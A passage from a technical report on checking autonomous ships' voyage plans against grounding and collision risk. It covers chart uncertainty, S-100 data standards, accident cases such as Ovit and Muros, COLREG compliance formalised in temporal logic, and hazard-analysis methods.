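With the same route, draught, tide and speed, the tanker has 1.05 m to spare in zone B but is 0.40 m short in zone C. The shortfall means that the chart is not good enough to rule out touching bottom, not that the ship will do so. The planner could choose deeper water, a higher tide or a lower speed, or the ship could load less cargo. At 6 knots, the squat falls to 0.29 m, which leaves 0.46 m to spare in zone C.

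If the company requires 1.0 m after all these allowances, the route meets that requirement in zone B by only 5 cm. On a tide falling at 0.3 m an hour, that margin lasts about ten minutes. A checker is therefore more useful if it reports when each leg is safe than if it reports only a single pass.

Zones A2 and B produce the same clearance, but it is less reliable in zone B. Surveyors searched the whole seabed in zone A2 but may have missed a rock in zone B, and the uncertainty figure covers only errors in the depths they measured. The checker should therefore report the zone as well as the clearance, and a flag state could reasonably require more clearance in zone B for a ship with nobody on board. In zone D, or where nobody has assessed the data, the checker should refer the leg to the master.

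According to the Dutch Safety Board, the cargo ship Nova Cura ran aground at operating speed north of Lesbos, where its electronic chart showed deeper water. The ship was a total loss. A checker that assumed the charted depth was correct would probably have passed the route.

Charted shoals can also be in the wrong place, so the checker can widen the corridor by the position uncertainty. On the small cargo ship's coastal leg, the 10 m contour is 560 m south of the line at its closest point. The corridor reaches 185 m south of the line before any allowance for chart error, 235 m in zone B and 685 m in zone C. The leg therefore passes in zone B but fails in zone C. If the leg were moved half a mile north, which the ship needed anyway to leave room for collision avoidance, it would pass in both zones.

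IMO's 2022 standards let the mariner choose whether warnings about nearby hazards take chart accuracy into account. That choice makes sense for an officer who knows the area, but the warnings should always account for chart accuracy when nobody will examine the plan leg by leg.

Using every allowance in full would close many channels in zone C waters, where ships regularly sail, because it adds 500 m to each side of the corridor. Simply adding the allowances together also assumes that the survey error is as large as the zone allows at the moment the ship meets its worst wave. A company's required clearance may already include something for chart errors, in which case the checker would count them twice. These are good reasons for paying for a better survey or stating exactly what the required clearance covers, but not for setting the uncertainty to zero because a plan has failed.

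### What the S-100 standards add

An ECDIS relies mainly on the safety contour rather than this full calculation. To keep 1.0 m of clearance in zone B, the tanker needs a charted depth of 14.95 m. If the chart has contours only at 10 and 20 m, the ECDIS will use the 20 m contour and treat the 15 m leg as unsafe, even though the route passes the calculation.

The IHO's S-100 framework is a set of data standards that can supply the missing detail. With it, systems can overlay several kinds of data on a new form of ENC and use them together.

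| Standard | What it contains | Use in a grounding check |
|---|---|---|
| S-101 | The new ENC | Finds land, hazards and restricted areas |
| S-102 | A detailed grid of seabed depths | Draws a contour at the depth this ship needs |
| S-104 | Water levels | Supplies the tide for the planned arrival time |
| S-111 | Surface currents | Improves estimates of arrival time and squat |
| S-124 | Navigational warnings | Adds hazards reported since the last chart update |
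| S-129 | Under-keel clearance management | Lets the checker compare its result with a port's calculation |
| S-421 | Route plans | Sends the same route to the ship, the shore office and the checker |

In Riviera's *S-100 will revolutionise navigation*, an equipment maker's representative says S-102 gridded depths will allow a finer safety contour, so mariners will no longer have to work around an overly cautious one. But the checker should still test charted rocks and wrecks separately, because the depth given for a grid cell can miss a rock.

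In early trials in the Tory Channel, where currents are strong, New Zealand compared S-100 data with existing ENCs. IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026) reports that S-102 depths improved scores for understanding the charted surroundings in an emergency by 19% and for decision support by 58%. These scores come from surveys, observations and debriefings, and IHO does not say how many people took part. They suggest that mariners find the data helpful but don't show how many unsafe routes an automatic check would catch.

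S-421 covers how a route plan is transmitted, not whether it is safe. IMO's *Proposal for a new output* describes secure machine-to-machine exchange of route plans in standard formats. With this exchange, nobody would have to retype the waypoints when a ship receives its plan from shore.

The product standards in the table, apart from S-421, came into force in January 2026. IHO's *Standards in Force* lists 12 November 2026 as the start date for the current rules on combining the layers and for a new set of ECDIS test data. Ships will take longer to benefit. New ECDIS installations have been allowed to follow the revised IMO standards since 1 January 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2029. Sperry Marine, an equipment maker, says the necessary test standard is due in July 2027 and considers EU type approval unlikely before mid-2028.

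The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO, 2025) also expects approved equipment to go on sale in 2028. Owners will not have to replace their existing ECDIS, and there is no date for withdrawing today's charts. Coverage will be limited at first, and major ports will probably get priority. IHO (2025) expects gaps in the coverage of later products and does not expect IMO to make those products mandatory.

Port authorities and other users outside IMO's equipment rules can already work with S-100 data, so a shipping company could check its plans ashore against S-102 depths years before those data are available on the bridge. The company would then need a procedure for handling conflicting results, because the check ashore may pass a leg that sets off the safety contour alarm on board.

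### Two routes across charted banks

In September 2013, the tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait while carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), an inexperienced third officer had planned a route directly over the bank. The third officer checked the route by scrolling along each leg and zooming in, but neither the second officer nor the master checked it before departure. After the ship stopped, the officer of the watch took 19 minutes to realise that it was aground. The ship floated free on the rising tide with superficial damage.

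Investigators later opened the ECDIS route-check page, which listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank and clearly marked the route as unsafe. Near the bottom, the page also said "no alarms", which referred to the system's data inputs. When investigators showed the page to Ovit's officers, the officers took those words to mean the route had no hazards.

The settings were also poor. The cross-track limit was zero, so the corridor had no width. The check still found the bank because the line crossed it, but it could have missed a rock 50 m to one side. The safety contour was at the 30 m default, as on the tanker described earlier, which was very probably the same ship. The company's formula gave (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 m, for which the ECDIS would have used the 20 m contour. MAIB concluded that, with the contour at 30 m, crossing it had become routine. The officer was also using a 1:350,000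 chart, although a 1:45,000 chart was on board.

Muros, whose second officer had redrawn the route across Haisborough Sand, had the same model of ECDIS. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) explains why the officer thought the new track was clear. The officer dragged several waypoints west and scanned the new line. It seemed to pass close to Cross Sand, a bank farther south, so the officer zoomed in, and a more detailed chart showed the line more than a mile from the shallows. Haisborough Sand looked much like Cross Sand on the small-scale chart, and the officer assumed without zooming in that the line would clear it by a similar distance.

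The two charts had scales of 1:700,000 and 1:90,000. An automatic check that always uses the more detailed chart avoids this problem, and Muros had one. When the officer saved the route, the ECDIS checked the whole voyage from berth to berth and produced more than 3,000 warnings, including one about Haisborough Sand. The officer assumed that the hazards were mostly in the port approaches and closed the window. Muros had a draught of over 6 m, while the depth at the centre of the bank was much less than 5 m before adding 1.2 m of tide. Salvors took six days to refloat the ship, which then had to be towed to Rotterdam because its rudder was damaged.

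The cargo ship CFL Performer had run aground on the same bank in 2008, also after an officer adjusted the route on the ECDIS and gave it only a cursory check.

### Why crews stop reading the warnings

Reading 3,000 warnings at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours, but Muros ran aground less than three hours after the officer changed the route. If only one of those warnings matters, an officer who dismisses them all is right about 99.97% of them but misses the one that could have prevented the grounding.

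Alarms during the voyage can have the same effect. On Muros, someone had disabled the audible alarm with software that normally only service engineers use, and the zone ahead of the ship that should have triggered warnings was inactive. MAIB found that the crew considered the lack of alarms beneficial. The ferry Commodore Clipper hit a charted shoal near Guernsey in July 2014. Its operator had let crews across the fleet switch off audible ECDIS alarms because masters found the noise distracting.

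Accident reports focus on voyages that went wrong, so British and Danish investigators also studied ordinary ones. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* describes interviews with 155 ECDIS users and observations on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. The resulting study, DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), reports that users most valued the continuous display of the ship's position and were most often annoyed by the number of alerts during planning and monitoring. Voyage planners most often complained that the safety contour could not properly define safe water.

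Crews disabled or silenced the alerts, or routinely accepted them without investigating the cause. The study also cites a 2019 survey by the marine insurer Shipowners' Club, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigation. The figure was 44% among masters and 60% among third officers.

Too many warnings may not fully explain why crews disable or ignore alerts. DMAIB found it difficult to understand why they also did so in open water, where there are far fewer alerts. Habits from busy port approaches may carry over, or crews may find it too much trouble to change the settings for each part of the voyage. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, reports that most respondents thought ECDIS improved safety, but that they did not apply settings such as the safety contour consistently.

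### When a machine has to act on the result

Alarm fatigue does not affect an ANS, but its developers still have to decide how it should respond to warnings. If every warning stops the ship, a voyage like that of Muros can never begin. If the software filters out minor warnings, a mistake in the filter can be as dangerous as a mistake in the depth calculation, so the filter needs equally thorough testing.

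The checker should distinguish between faults that block a plan and information that the ship can just record. Land in the corridor, too little clearance or a missing chart would block the plan, while a buoy near the route would only go into the log. The checker would then report one result for each leg (pass, fail or not checked), with the smallest clearance and the hazard responsible. A master could review that list in minutes, and an ANS could act on it without interpreting thousands of messages.

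Some legs will regularly fail the check even though ships use them safely, for example in a dredged channel where the port has better depth data than the chart. The master or the company could accept such a leg in advance, but only for a stated draught, speed, range of tides and chart edition. Without those limits, a leg accepted for the small cargo ship's ballast draught of 5.1 m would still be accepted when the ship is loaded to 6.8 m.

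The checker must also compare a revised plan with the last approved version. The officer on Muros had moved only a few waypoints, so a list of hazards new since the master's approval would have been much shorter than 3,000 lines and would have included Haisborough Sand. The checker must still retest the unchanged legs, because a change in route length alters the arrival time, and therefore the tide, at every later point.

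Software can also misread a status message, as Ovit's officers misread "no alarms". If an ANS relies on a status field that covers only sensor faults, it may treat every unsafe route as safe. It should require an explicit pass for each leg, along with the draught, cross-track limit and chart cell that the checker used. A zero cross-track limit, a default safety contour or no reply from the checker should prevent a pass.

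If a check blocks too many safe routes, there will be pressure to weaken it, much as constant noise led the ferry company to allow silent alarms. Companies should count how often masters override a failed leg and find out why. Frequent overrides in one port may mean the checker needs better depth data. If they occur everywhere, the limits may be wrong, or masters may be approving exceptions without looking at them.

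Surveyors can test the arrangement by loading deliberately bad routes, such as a leg across a bank, a turn that cuts over a shoal, a passage timed for the wrong tide or a leg with no suitable chart. Ten days before Ovit ran aground, an inspector working under an oil industry scheme described its passage plan as well prepared and noted that the officers had their ECDIS training certificates. Testing those officers with one bad route would have shown within minutes whether they could read the check page.

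## How can a plan be checked against collision?

Charts show shoals and wrecks but not the other ships that a vessel will meet, so no check before departure can show that a plan is free of collision risk. A checker can still test whether the route follows the traffic lanes and each leg leaves room to turn away from another ship, and can estimate how many encounters to expect. Avoiding collisions in those encounters depends on the collision-avoidance function, which needs its own safety evidence.

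### What a checker can test before departure

Rule 10 of COLREG covers traffic separation schemes. A ship using a lane must travel in the lane's direction, and a ship that has to cross a lane must keep its heading as close to a right angle to that direction as practicable. ENCs store the direction of each lane, so software can compare it with the route. The rule doesn't give a tolerance in degrees, so the company has to choose one.

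The crossing rule applies to a ship's heading, but a route consists of tracks over the seabed. If a ship crosses at 12 knots and a 2-knot current runs along the lane, its track will be about 9 degrees off the right angle even though its heading complies with the rule. A checker that tests only the track could therefore reject a correct crossing. Being in the correct lane gives a ship no priority, because the other collision rules still apply there.

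To test for room to manoeuvre, the checker can assume that another ship approaches head-on and does nothing to avoid a collision. The ship following the plan (own ship) must then create the whole passing distance by moving to starboard. If the company wants ships to pass at least 0.5 nautical miles apart, each leg needs 926 m of safe water to starboard. The small cargo ship's coastal leg fails because the 10 m contour is only 560 m from the planned track. Moving the leg half a mile north gives it nearly 1,500 m, so it passes. Many channels are too narrow for this test. In those channels, the checker should report that the ship may have to slow down or stop instead of turning.

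A planner can estimate traffic from AIS records, supplemented by ferry timetables and the location of fishing grounds. It can then time the voyage to cross a ferry route between sailings or pass a fishing fleet in daylight. To compare the risk on different routes, it also needs a way to estimate how many collisions to expect from a given amount of traffic.

### From traffic to expected collisions

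The standard method comes from IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation such as buoys and lights. IALA's *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis* describes IWRAP, a program that represents traffic as legs between waypoints, with the number, size, type and sideways spread of the ships on each leg. The basic formula is:

expected collisions = geometric collision candidates × causation probability

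A candidate is a pair of ships that would touch if neither took action. The causation probability is the proportion of candidates that end in a collision.

Suppose a ferry service crosses a lane 3,500 times a year at right angles, and 40,000 ships a year use the lane. All the ships travel at 15 knots and are about 150 m long. For this simple case, the number of candidates a year is:

candidates = Q₁ × Q₂ × D × √2 / V

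Q₁ is the number of crossings per year, and Q₂ is the number of ships using the lane per year. V is the distance a ship would cover in a year at that speed, about 243,500 km. D is the width of the band within which two hulls would touch, about 0.25 km. The result is roughly 200 candidates a year, or one for every 17 crossings.

A commonly used causation probability for crossing encounters is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which gives:

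200 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.026 collisions a year

That is about one collision every 38 years. The figure is very uncertain. Some published probabilities for crossings are about half as high, but IALA's *Causation Probabilities from Literature* includes multipliers of 2 or 8 for waters with frequent fog. With a multiplier of 8, the same ferry service could have a collision about every five years.

Comparisons between routes are more reliable. If another crossing point halves the number of collision candidates, it halves the expected collisions whatever the causation probability is, as long as visibility and the type of encounter stay the same. A checker can therefore use the method to rank routes even when the figures for individual routes are not trustworthy.

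The causation probability reflects how well people on watch take evasive action, so a company cannot simply apply it to an autonomous ship. At a causation probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, only about 1.3 of every 10,000 collision candidates end in collision, and crews prevent many of the rest. Accident statistics leave out these successes. Studies have blamed people for between 43% and 96% of marine accidents, but those figures do not show that software would prevent most of them. An avoidance system would also have to prevent the collisions that crews already prevent.

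Software also fails differently from people. It does not fall asleep, but it may misjudge the same kind of fishing boat every time, and every ship running that version will have the same fault. The causation probability also depends on the other ship's crew, who may react differently to a ship with nobody on its bridge. Each avoidance system therefore needs its own estimate, which takes a great many simulated encounters.

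### One crossing encounter in numbers

During the voyage, a collision check usually starts with the closest point of approach (CPA). Suppose own ship is heading north at 15 knots, and another power-driven ship, 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045°, is heading west at the same speed.

With east and north as the two coordinates, the other ship's relative position is r = (4.24, 4.24) miles. Its velocity relative to own ship is:

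v = (−15, 0) − (0, 15) = (−15, −15) knots

The time to CPA is then:

t = −(r · v) / |v|² = 127.3 / 450 = 0.283 hours, or about 17 minutes

At that time, r + vt is zero, so the ships will collide if neither changes course or speed. Under Rule 15, own ship must give way because the other ship is on its starboard side, and it should avoid crossing ahead. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, should at first keep its course and speed.

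Own ship can comply by turning to starboard and passing behind the other ship. The table shows the effect of a 30-degree turn at different distances, assuming the turn is instantaneous.

| Distance when own ship turns | Time left before collision | CPA after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 17 minutes | 1.55 miles |
| 3 miles | 8.5 minutes | 0.78 miles |
| 1 mile | 2.8 minutes | 0.26 miles, or about 480 m |

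These calculations also depend on accurate tracking. If the other ship is heading 273° instead of 270°, the original CPA is about 290 m, not zero. Software that treats the CPA as exact may react late or change its decision when the next radar measurement arrives.

### Turning a rule into a formula

A CPA calculation shows whether ships are on a collision course, but not whether own ship then obeys COLREG. To check that automatically, researchers translate the rules into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at all times or at some moment within a given period.

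Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, provide the starting point for much of the recent work. With their time limits filled in and the notation slightly simplified, their rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is:

G( persistent crossing ⇒ ( F[0, 130 s] crossing manoeuvre ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] no collision possible ) )

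G means "at every moment", and F means "at some moment within this interval". The arrow means "if, then", and ∧ means "and". If a crossing situation begins and is set to last at least 60 seconds, the ship must make a clear turn to starboard within 130 seconds. The ships must also be off their collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds.

Each phrase in the formula stands for a calculation. "Crossing" combines the other ship's relative position and heading with a test for a collision course, and "crossing manoeuvre" requires a turn of at least 20 degrees. Software can run these calculations at every step of a simulated or recorded encounter and identify when the ship broke the rule.

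Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic, also measures the margin by which a ship passes or fails a test. If the test requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, a ship that turns 21 degrees passes by 1 degree, and one that turns 40 degrees passes by 20. Test engineers can use this margin to search for encounters in which the software comes close to breaking a rule.

### Learned avoidance with a proof

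Krasowski and Althoff also built the formulas into a planner trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, separate software works out which rule applies and removes every action that would break it, so the learned policy can choose only from the remaining actions. If own ship must stand on, it may only keep its course and speed. If it must give way, the software builds manoeuvres from 40-second segments and keeps those that end the collision course without the two ships' predicted positions overlapping.

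The researchers created 2,000 critical encounters and set aside 30% of them for testing. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Planner | Reached its goal | Collided | Average rule violations per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a reward for following COLREG | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Trained with a reward for following COLREG | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Restricted to verified actions | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

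Rewarding compliance made only a modest difference, while restricting the planner's actions eliminated violations but meant it reached slightly fewer goals. Adding the restriction after training worked much less well. With this later restriction, the planner trained with the COLREG reward reached its goal in only 47.6% of the constructed encounters, although it did so in 82.4% of 49 encounters taken from real traffic. A supplier that adds a safety filter to a finished product should therefore expect to retest the whole system, and perhaps retrain it.

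The proof covers compliance with the formal rules but does not guarantee that the ship will never collide. The absence of collisions is a test result. When a collision becomes imminent, the software switches to an emergency manoeuvre, which Krasowski and Althoff could not verify because COLREG does not define how to minimise the risk at that point. The emergency manoeuvre was active for about 6% of the time steps in the constructed encounters.

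The proof also depends on several assumptions about the other ship and its surroundings:

- There is only one other ship, and both ships are power-driven.
- They are on the open sea, with no traffic lanes or fixed obstacles.
- Own ship knows the other ship's position, course and speed without error.
- The encounter starts before any of the avoidance rules apply.
- While own ship gives way, the other ship keeps its course and speed.
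- For predicting emergencies, the other ship's speed never exceeds 10 m/s (about 19 knots), and its acceleration stays below a set limit.

The last assumption does not hold for a container ship travelling at 22 knots, and the second does not hold on the small cargo ship's coastal leg. A turn to starboard that the software has verified as clear of the other ship could still run own ship aground on the bank. A coastal ship needs a single system that addresses both collision and grounding, such as the one in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026).

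### Harder encounters and less certain tracking

Later work tested learned planners in more difficult encounters. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes software that searches for encounters in which the planner breaks a rule even though the other ship obeys the rules that apply to it. The planner then trains on those encounters.

Each planner was tested on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 difficult ones. The table shows how often each planner complied when a give-way rule applied.

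| Training method | Compliance, random encounters | Compliance, difficult encounters | Reached its goal, random encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random encounters | 78.3% | 35.9% | 75.1% |
| Difficult encounters | 89–90% | 72–73% | 44–47% |

Training on difficult encounters clearly improves compliance with the rules, but the planner then reaches its destination far less often. It still breaks the rules in more than a quarter of difficult encounters, and its compliance is not guaranteed. The researchers suggest combining it with a verified safeguard, such as the earlier planner's restriction on actions.

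The study also shows that a compliance figure can mislead if it includes encounters in which no give-way rule applied. Including them raises the ordinary planner's compliance on random encounters from 78.3% to 95.7%. A flag state that receives a figure such as "96% COLREG-compliant" should ask in what share of the encounters a give-way rule applied.

*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) addresses the assumption of perfect knowledge about the other ship. The team made about 100 trial runs with model ships to measure the effects of waves and other disturbances, then used the results in a simulator to calculate a region that should contain the other ship's next positions at least 95% of the time. The monitor applies the temporal-logic formula to the whole region, and own ship takes evasive action if any position in it could meet the conditions for an encounter.

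They tested this with a 1 m model tug and a 2.6 m model drillship in a laboratory pool. These are the results for head-on encounters in waves:

| Monitoring method | Encounters | Detected | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to CPA and relative position | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Temporal logic with one predicted track | 8 | 75% | 38% |
| Temporal logic with a region of possible tracks | 8 | 100% | 0% |

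Temporal logic alone did worse than the conventional CPA method, so the improvement came from allowing for uncertainty. The CPA method also reacted earlier on average, but less consistently. With only eight to ten encounters per method, the collision rates are very rough estimates. The pool tests used a motion-capture system to locate both models, while a ship at sea has to rely on radar, AIS and cameras.

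### Can software recognise good seamanship?

A precise formula can still misrepresent the rule. Rule 8 requires action "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship, but does not specify a time or distance. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) notes that the rules are written for people and contain few figures. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) makes a similar point about judging compliance. A formula can also omit what an experienced officer might know, such as that the other ship will turn at the next buoy or that a technically correct turn would confuse a third ship.

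The angle used to define a head-on encounter can change what a ship must do. Krasowski and Althoff set their head-on tolerance at 5 degrees, while Dietrich and colleagues, who include Krasowski, count a ship within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on. A ship approaching from 7 degrees to port could therefore be head-on under the 10-degree limit, so that own ship must turn to starboard, but crossing under the 5-degree limit, so that own ship must keep its course.

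Small changes in timing can also affect the results. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), which simulates ships that react to each other under COLREG, reports that a tanker complied with the rules in 85% of cases. Allowing 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre raised this to 92%, without any improvement in the tanker's seamanship.

In the crossing example, the passing distance depends on what counts as "ample time". The two studies by Krasowski and colleagues that trained planners use a 420-second horizon to check for possible collisions. The ships in the example close at about 21 knots, so with that horizon they would be about 2.5 miles apart when the crossing rule first applied. A 30-degree turn at that point gives a CPA of 0.64 miles, compared with 1.55 miles if own ship turns at 6 miles. Some masters would accept 0.64 miles in busy waters, but many would want earlier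 action on the open sea.

One reply is that mariners should set the figures. *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* describes how a mariner drew diagrams for the scientists developing MAXCMAS, a collision-avoidance system. The diagrams showed encounter sectors and suitable actions. They make the mariner's judgement visible, so others can challenge it. The method works less well for judgements that experienced people make but cannot explain.

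*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes systems that avoid sharp limits by using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no. They combine distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". The advice changes gradually as a ship approaches, which seems closer to how an officer thinks. But someone still has to decide how the software translates distance and speed into those degrees.

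People also apply the rules inconsistently. The same review cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. Ambiguity caused trouble long before autonomous ships. When the tankers Pacific Glory and Allegro collided in 1970, for example, it was unclear whether they were in a crossing or an overtaking situation. Still, an analysis of collisions leaves out cases where an officer's judgement prevented one, so it cannot show that fixed limits would do better.

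Formulas cannot capture all of good seamanship, but they can set minimum requirements that software must meet in every test, such as turning the right way, turning far enough for others to notice and ending the collision course in time. Experienced masters can then review a sample of the encounters that pass and look for manoeuvres that are legal but foolish. The flag state should approve the figures in the formulas, because a developer who chooses them alone partly sets the standard for its own software.

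### When the other ship breaks the rules

COLREG covers cases where another ship does not comply. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship must act if the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision by its own action alone. Software therefore has to detect that the other ship is not giving way, and do so while there is still room to act.

When another ship is non-compliant, MAXCMAS waits for half of a set limit, then makes a large turn or stops. Krasowski and Althoff's planner calculates every position the other ship could reach within three minutes. If any of these positions overlaps own ship's path, the planner switches to an emergency manoeuvre.

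In their constructed encounters, the other ship held a nearly steady course, so the tests cover ships that fail to give way but not ships that suddenly turn towards own ship. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* reports collisions even for its rule-following ships when the other vessel did not react as COLREG requires. Good results against traffic that follows the rules may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour around a fishing boat whose skipper is busy with the nets.

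A developer could assume that every other ship might make the most dangerous manoeuvre it can. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) cites controllers designed for neighbouring vessels that try to cause a dangerous situation. This approach gives strong protection but requires a lot of sea room. At the maximum acceleration in Krasowski and Althoff's tests, a ship can be up to 730 m from its expected position after three minutes. Ships in a busy strait often pass closer than that, so a planner that guarded against every possible manoeuvre could spend much of the passage in emergency mode.

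A reasonable compromise is to expect other ships to follow the rules while always keeping an escape route open. This is another reason for the voyage plan to leave enough water to starboard.

### Several ships at once

COLREG mostly describes encounters between two ships, and its rules can conflict when there are three. For example, if a faster ship is overtaking own ship while another is crossing from starboard, own ship must keep its course and speed for the first but turn for the second. Krasowski and Althoff limited their proof to two ships for this reason, and argue that regulators need to supply the missing rules for encounters with more ships.

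Such conflicts may not be rare. Suppose one ship an hour, on average, requires own ship to apply an avoidance rule, and each encounter lasts 17 minutes. If the ships arrive at random, there is about a 25% chance that a second encounter will begin before the first ends. At three ships an hour, the chance rises to about 57%.

One approach is to combine the demands of several encounters into a single manoeuvre. The controller in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) weights each ship by encounter geometry, predicted passing distance and time to closest approach, then uses the combined weight to set one turn to starboard. The action is clear, but an investigator would find it hard to tell from the combined weight whether the USV had to break its duty to one of the other ships.

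*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes such conflicts explicit. The method ranks avoiding a collision above all other duties, but does not rank giving way against standing on, because COLREG does not. Software then looks for a combination of tracks in which no ship could do better under this ranking by changing only its own track.

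If a ship breaks a rule, the software checks all the other tracks available to it. The violation counts as forced if the ship could comply better with that rule only by making a collision more severe or by doing worse on another duty that ranks no lower. In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, there were no collisions and 13 violations, all forced. In one encounter, each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, so each gave way as required but broke its duty to stand on.

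This audit could be very useful for testing because it separates violations the software could have avoided from those the situation made unavoidable. But the result depends on the list of tracks, and a violation may look unavoidable only because a better track was missing from the list. In one encounter, a ship that broke a rule had only 36 tracks to choose from.

Coordinating real ships with the method would be harder. In the simulations, all the ships exchanged proposed tracks and committed to one before the encounter began. The more thorough procedure took 22 to 271 messages per encounter, while a quicker one averaged 11 to 18 but sometimes produced a worse solution. Conventional ships have no such system, and their officers have no duty to take part in one.

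Lercher and colleagues also tested whether the software could identify a ship that ignored the rules and went straight for its destination. It did so in three of four cases. In the fourth, the rules required the ship to go straight. Identifying the offender could help investigators after an accident, but it does not give the other ships more room to manoeuvre.

Regulators could remove some conflicts between duties by deciding which duty comes first. Many existing systems already rank the duty to give way above the duty to stand on, and Lercher and colleagues show how to add such a priority without making any previously illegal outcome legal. A common order would make autonomous ships more predictable to one another. Crews would benefit only if IMO added the same order to the rules that people follow.

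Until then, a checker can compare the traffic expected on each leg with the conditions covered by the evidence for the collision-avoidance system. If the system's proof covers only two ships on the open sea, a leg through a busy strait should not pass just because the route follows the traffic lanes. The planner could choose a quieter route or time, or the company could provide evidence for encounters with several ships. Otherwise, the plan should mark the leg as needing a qualified person ready to take over.

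## How can the planning software itself be shown to be safe?

A checker can reject an unsafe plan, but it cannot show how often the planner will produce one. Software that plans for a whole fleet may write thousands of plans a year, so the evidence that it is safe has to cover voyages not yet planned. Developers build that evidence by analysing hazards, testing in simulation and at sea, and in some cases proving that the code has a particular property.

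### Looking for hazards before testing

Chapter 7 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* requires a risk assessment, which can address the whole ship, individual functions or both. The assessment should cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. A random failure happens when a part breaks. A systematic failure results from inadequate work processes, for example when a developer misreads the format of a tide table. A systemic failure comes from how the system's parts fit together, including interactions nobody foresaw. Software does not wear out, so the planning software's own failures will mostly be systematic or systemic.

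The applicant also has to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Protection should come mainly from independent layers, with more layers for higher risks.

A footnote to the chapter lists suitable methods, including STPA and RBAT. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then maps which person or system controls what, and with what feedback. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to act, act when doing so is dangerous, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action.

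A planner's control actions include issuing a new route after a navigational warning. This action is unsafe if the planner issues the route after the ship has passed its last safe turning point. Suppose a ship travelling at 12 knots receives a warning of a new wreck 4 nautical miles ahead. It would reach the wreck in 20 minutes and must start turning at least 3 minutes before that, which leaves 17 minutes. The planner checks for new warnings every 10 minutes, so it may take up to 10 minutes to find this one. It then takes 2 minutes to draw a route and waits 1 minute for the checker, and the master is allowed 8 minutes to approve the result. The whole process can therefore take 21 minutes, which is 4 minutes too long.

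In the worst case, the new route is ready after 21 minutes, 4 minutes too late. Every part has met its own specification, so testing the parts separately would find nothing wrong. The analysis produces a testable safety constraint that the ship must have an approved route before its last safe turning point, or else slow down or stop. If the planner read warnings as they arrived, the worst case would fall to 11 minutes.

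The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) is specific to autonomous ships. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned it from DNV because flag states could interpret the existing approval process differently and so accept different levels of safety. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out 19 steps, from describing who or what performs each function to choosing measures that control the risk. For each function, pairing eight guidewords, such as "not provided" and "too early/late", with six types of cause gives 48 possible combinations. Analysts can merge those that lead to the same result.

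RBAT rates the severity of the worst outcome, the effectiveness of the protections, and the ship's exposure to conditions in which a fault could cause an accident. It does not estimate how often software will fail, because it is so hard to put a probability on systematic and systemic failures. Exposure is low if the ship spends less than 1% of a voyage phase in conditions where the fault could cause an accident, medium from 1 to 10%, and high above 10%. If the fault is a route that is too shallow, shallow water is one of these conditions, so a ship that spends 3 hours of a 20-hour coastal passage in shallow water would have high exposure.

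Leaving out a failure rate avoids false precision, but unreliable planning software can then receive the same risk rating as excellent software if both have the same protections. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether those protections work independently. When analysts examine one function, they assume that related functions work as intended. That assumption can fail if the draught value is wrong, because the error can corrupt the route, the check and the alarms together. Analysts should therefore trace each shared input through every system that uses it.

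### Searching for failures in simulation

Hazard analysis identifies what to test, but the number of possible tests is very large. A scenario is one combination of conditions, such as draught, departure time, wind and chart edition. Eight conditions with ten values each give 100 million scenarios. At one second per plan, testing them all would take more than three years on one computer.

Random sampling takes less computation, but most of the voyages it tests are easy. A better search needs a score that shows how close each test came to failure. Temporal logic, which researchers use to test compliance with COLREG, can provide such a score for grounding too. If the requirement is at least 1.5 m of under-keel clearance at every moment, the score is the smallest clearance on the voyage minus 1.5 m. A score of 0.4 m is a narrow pass, and a negative score is a failure.

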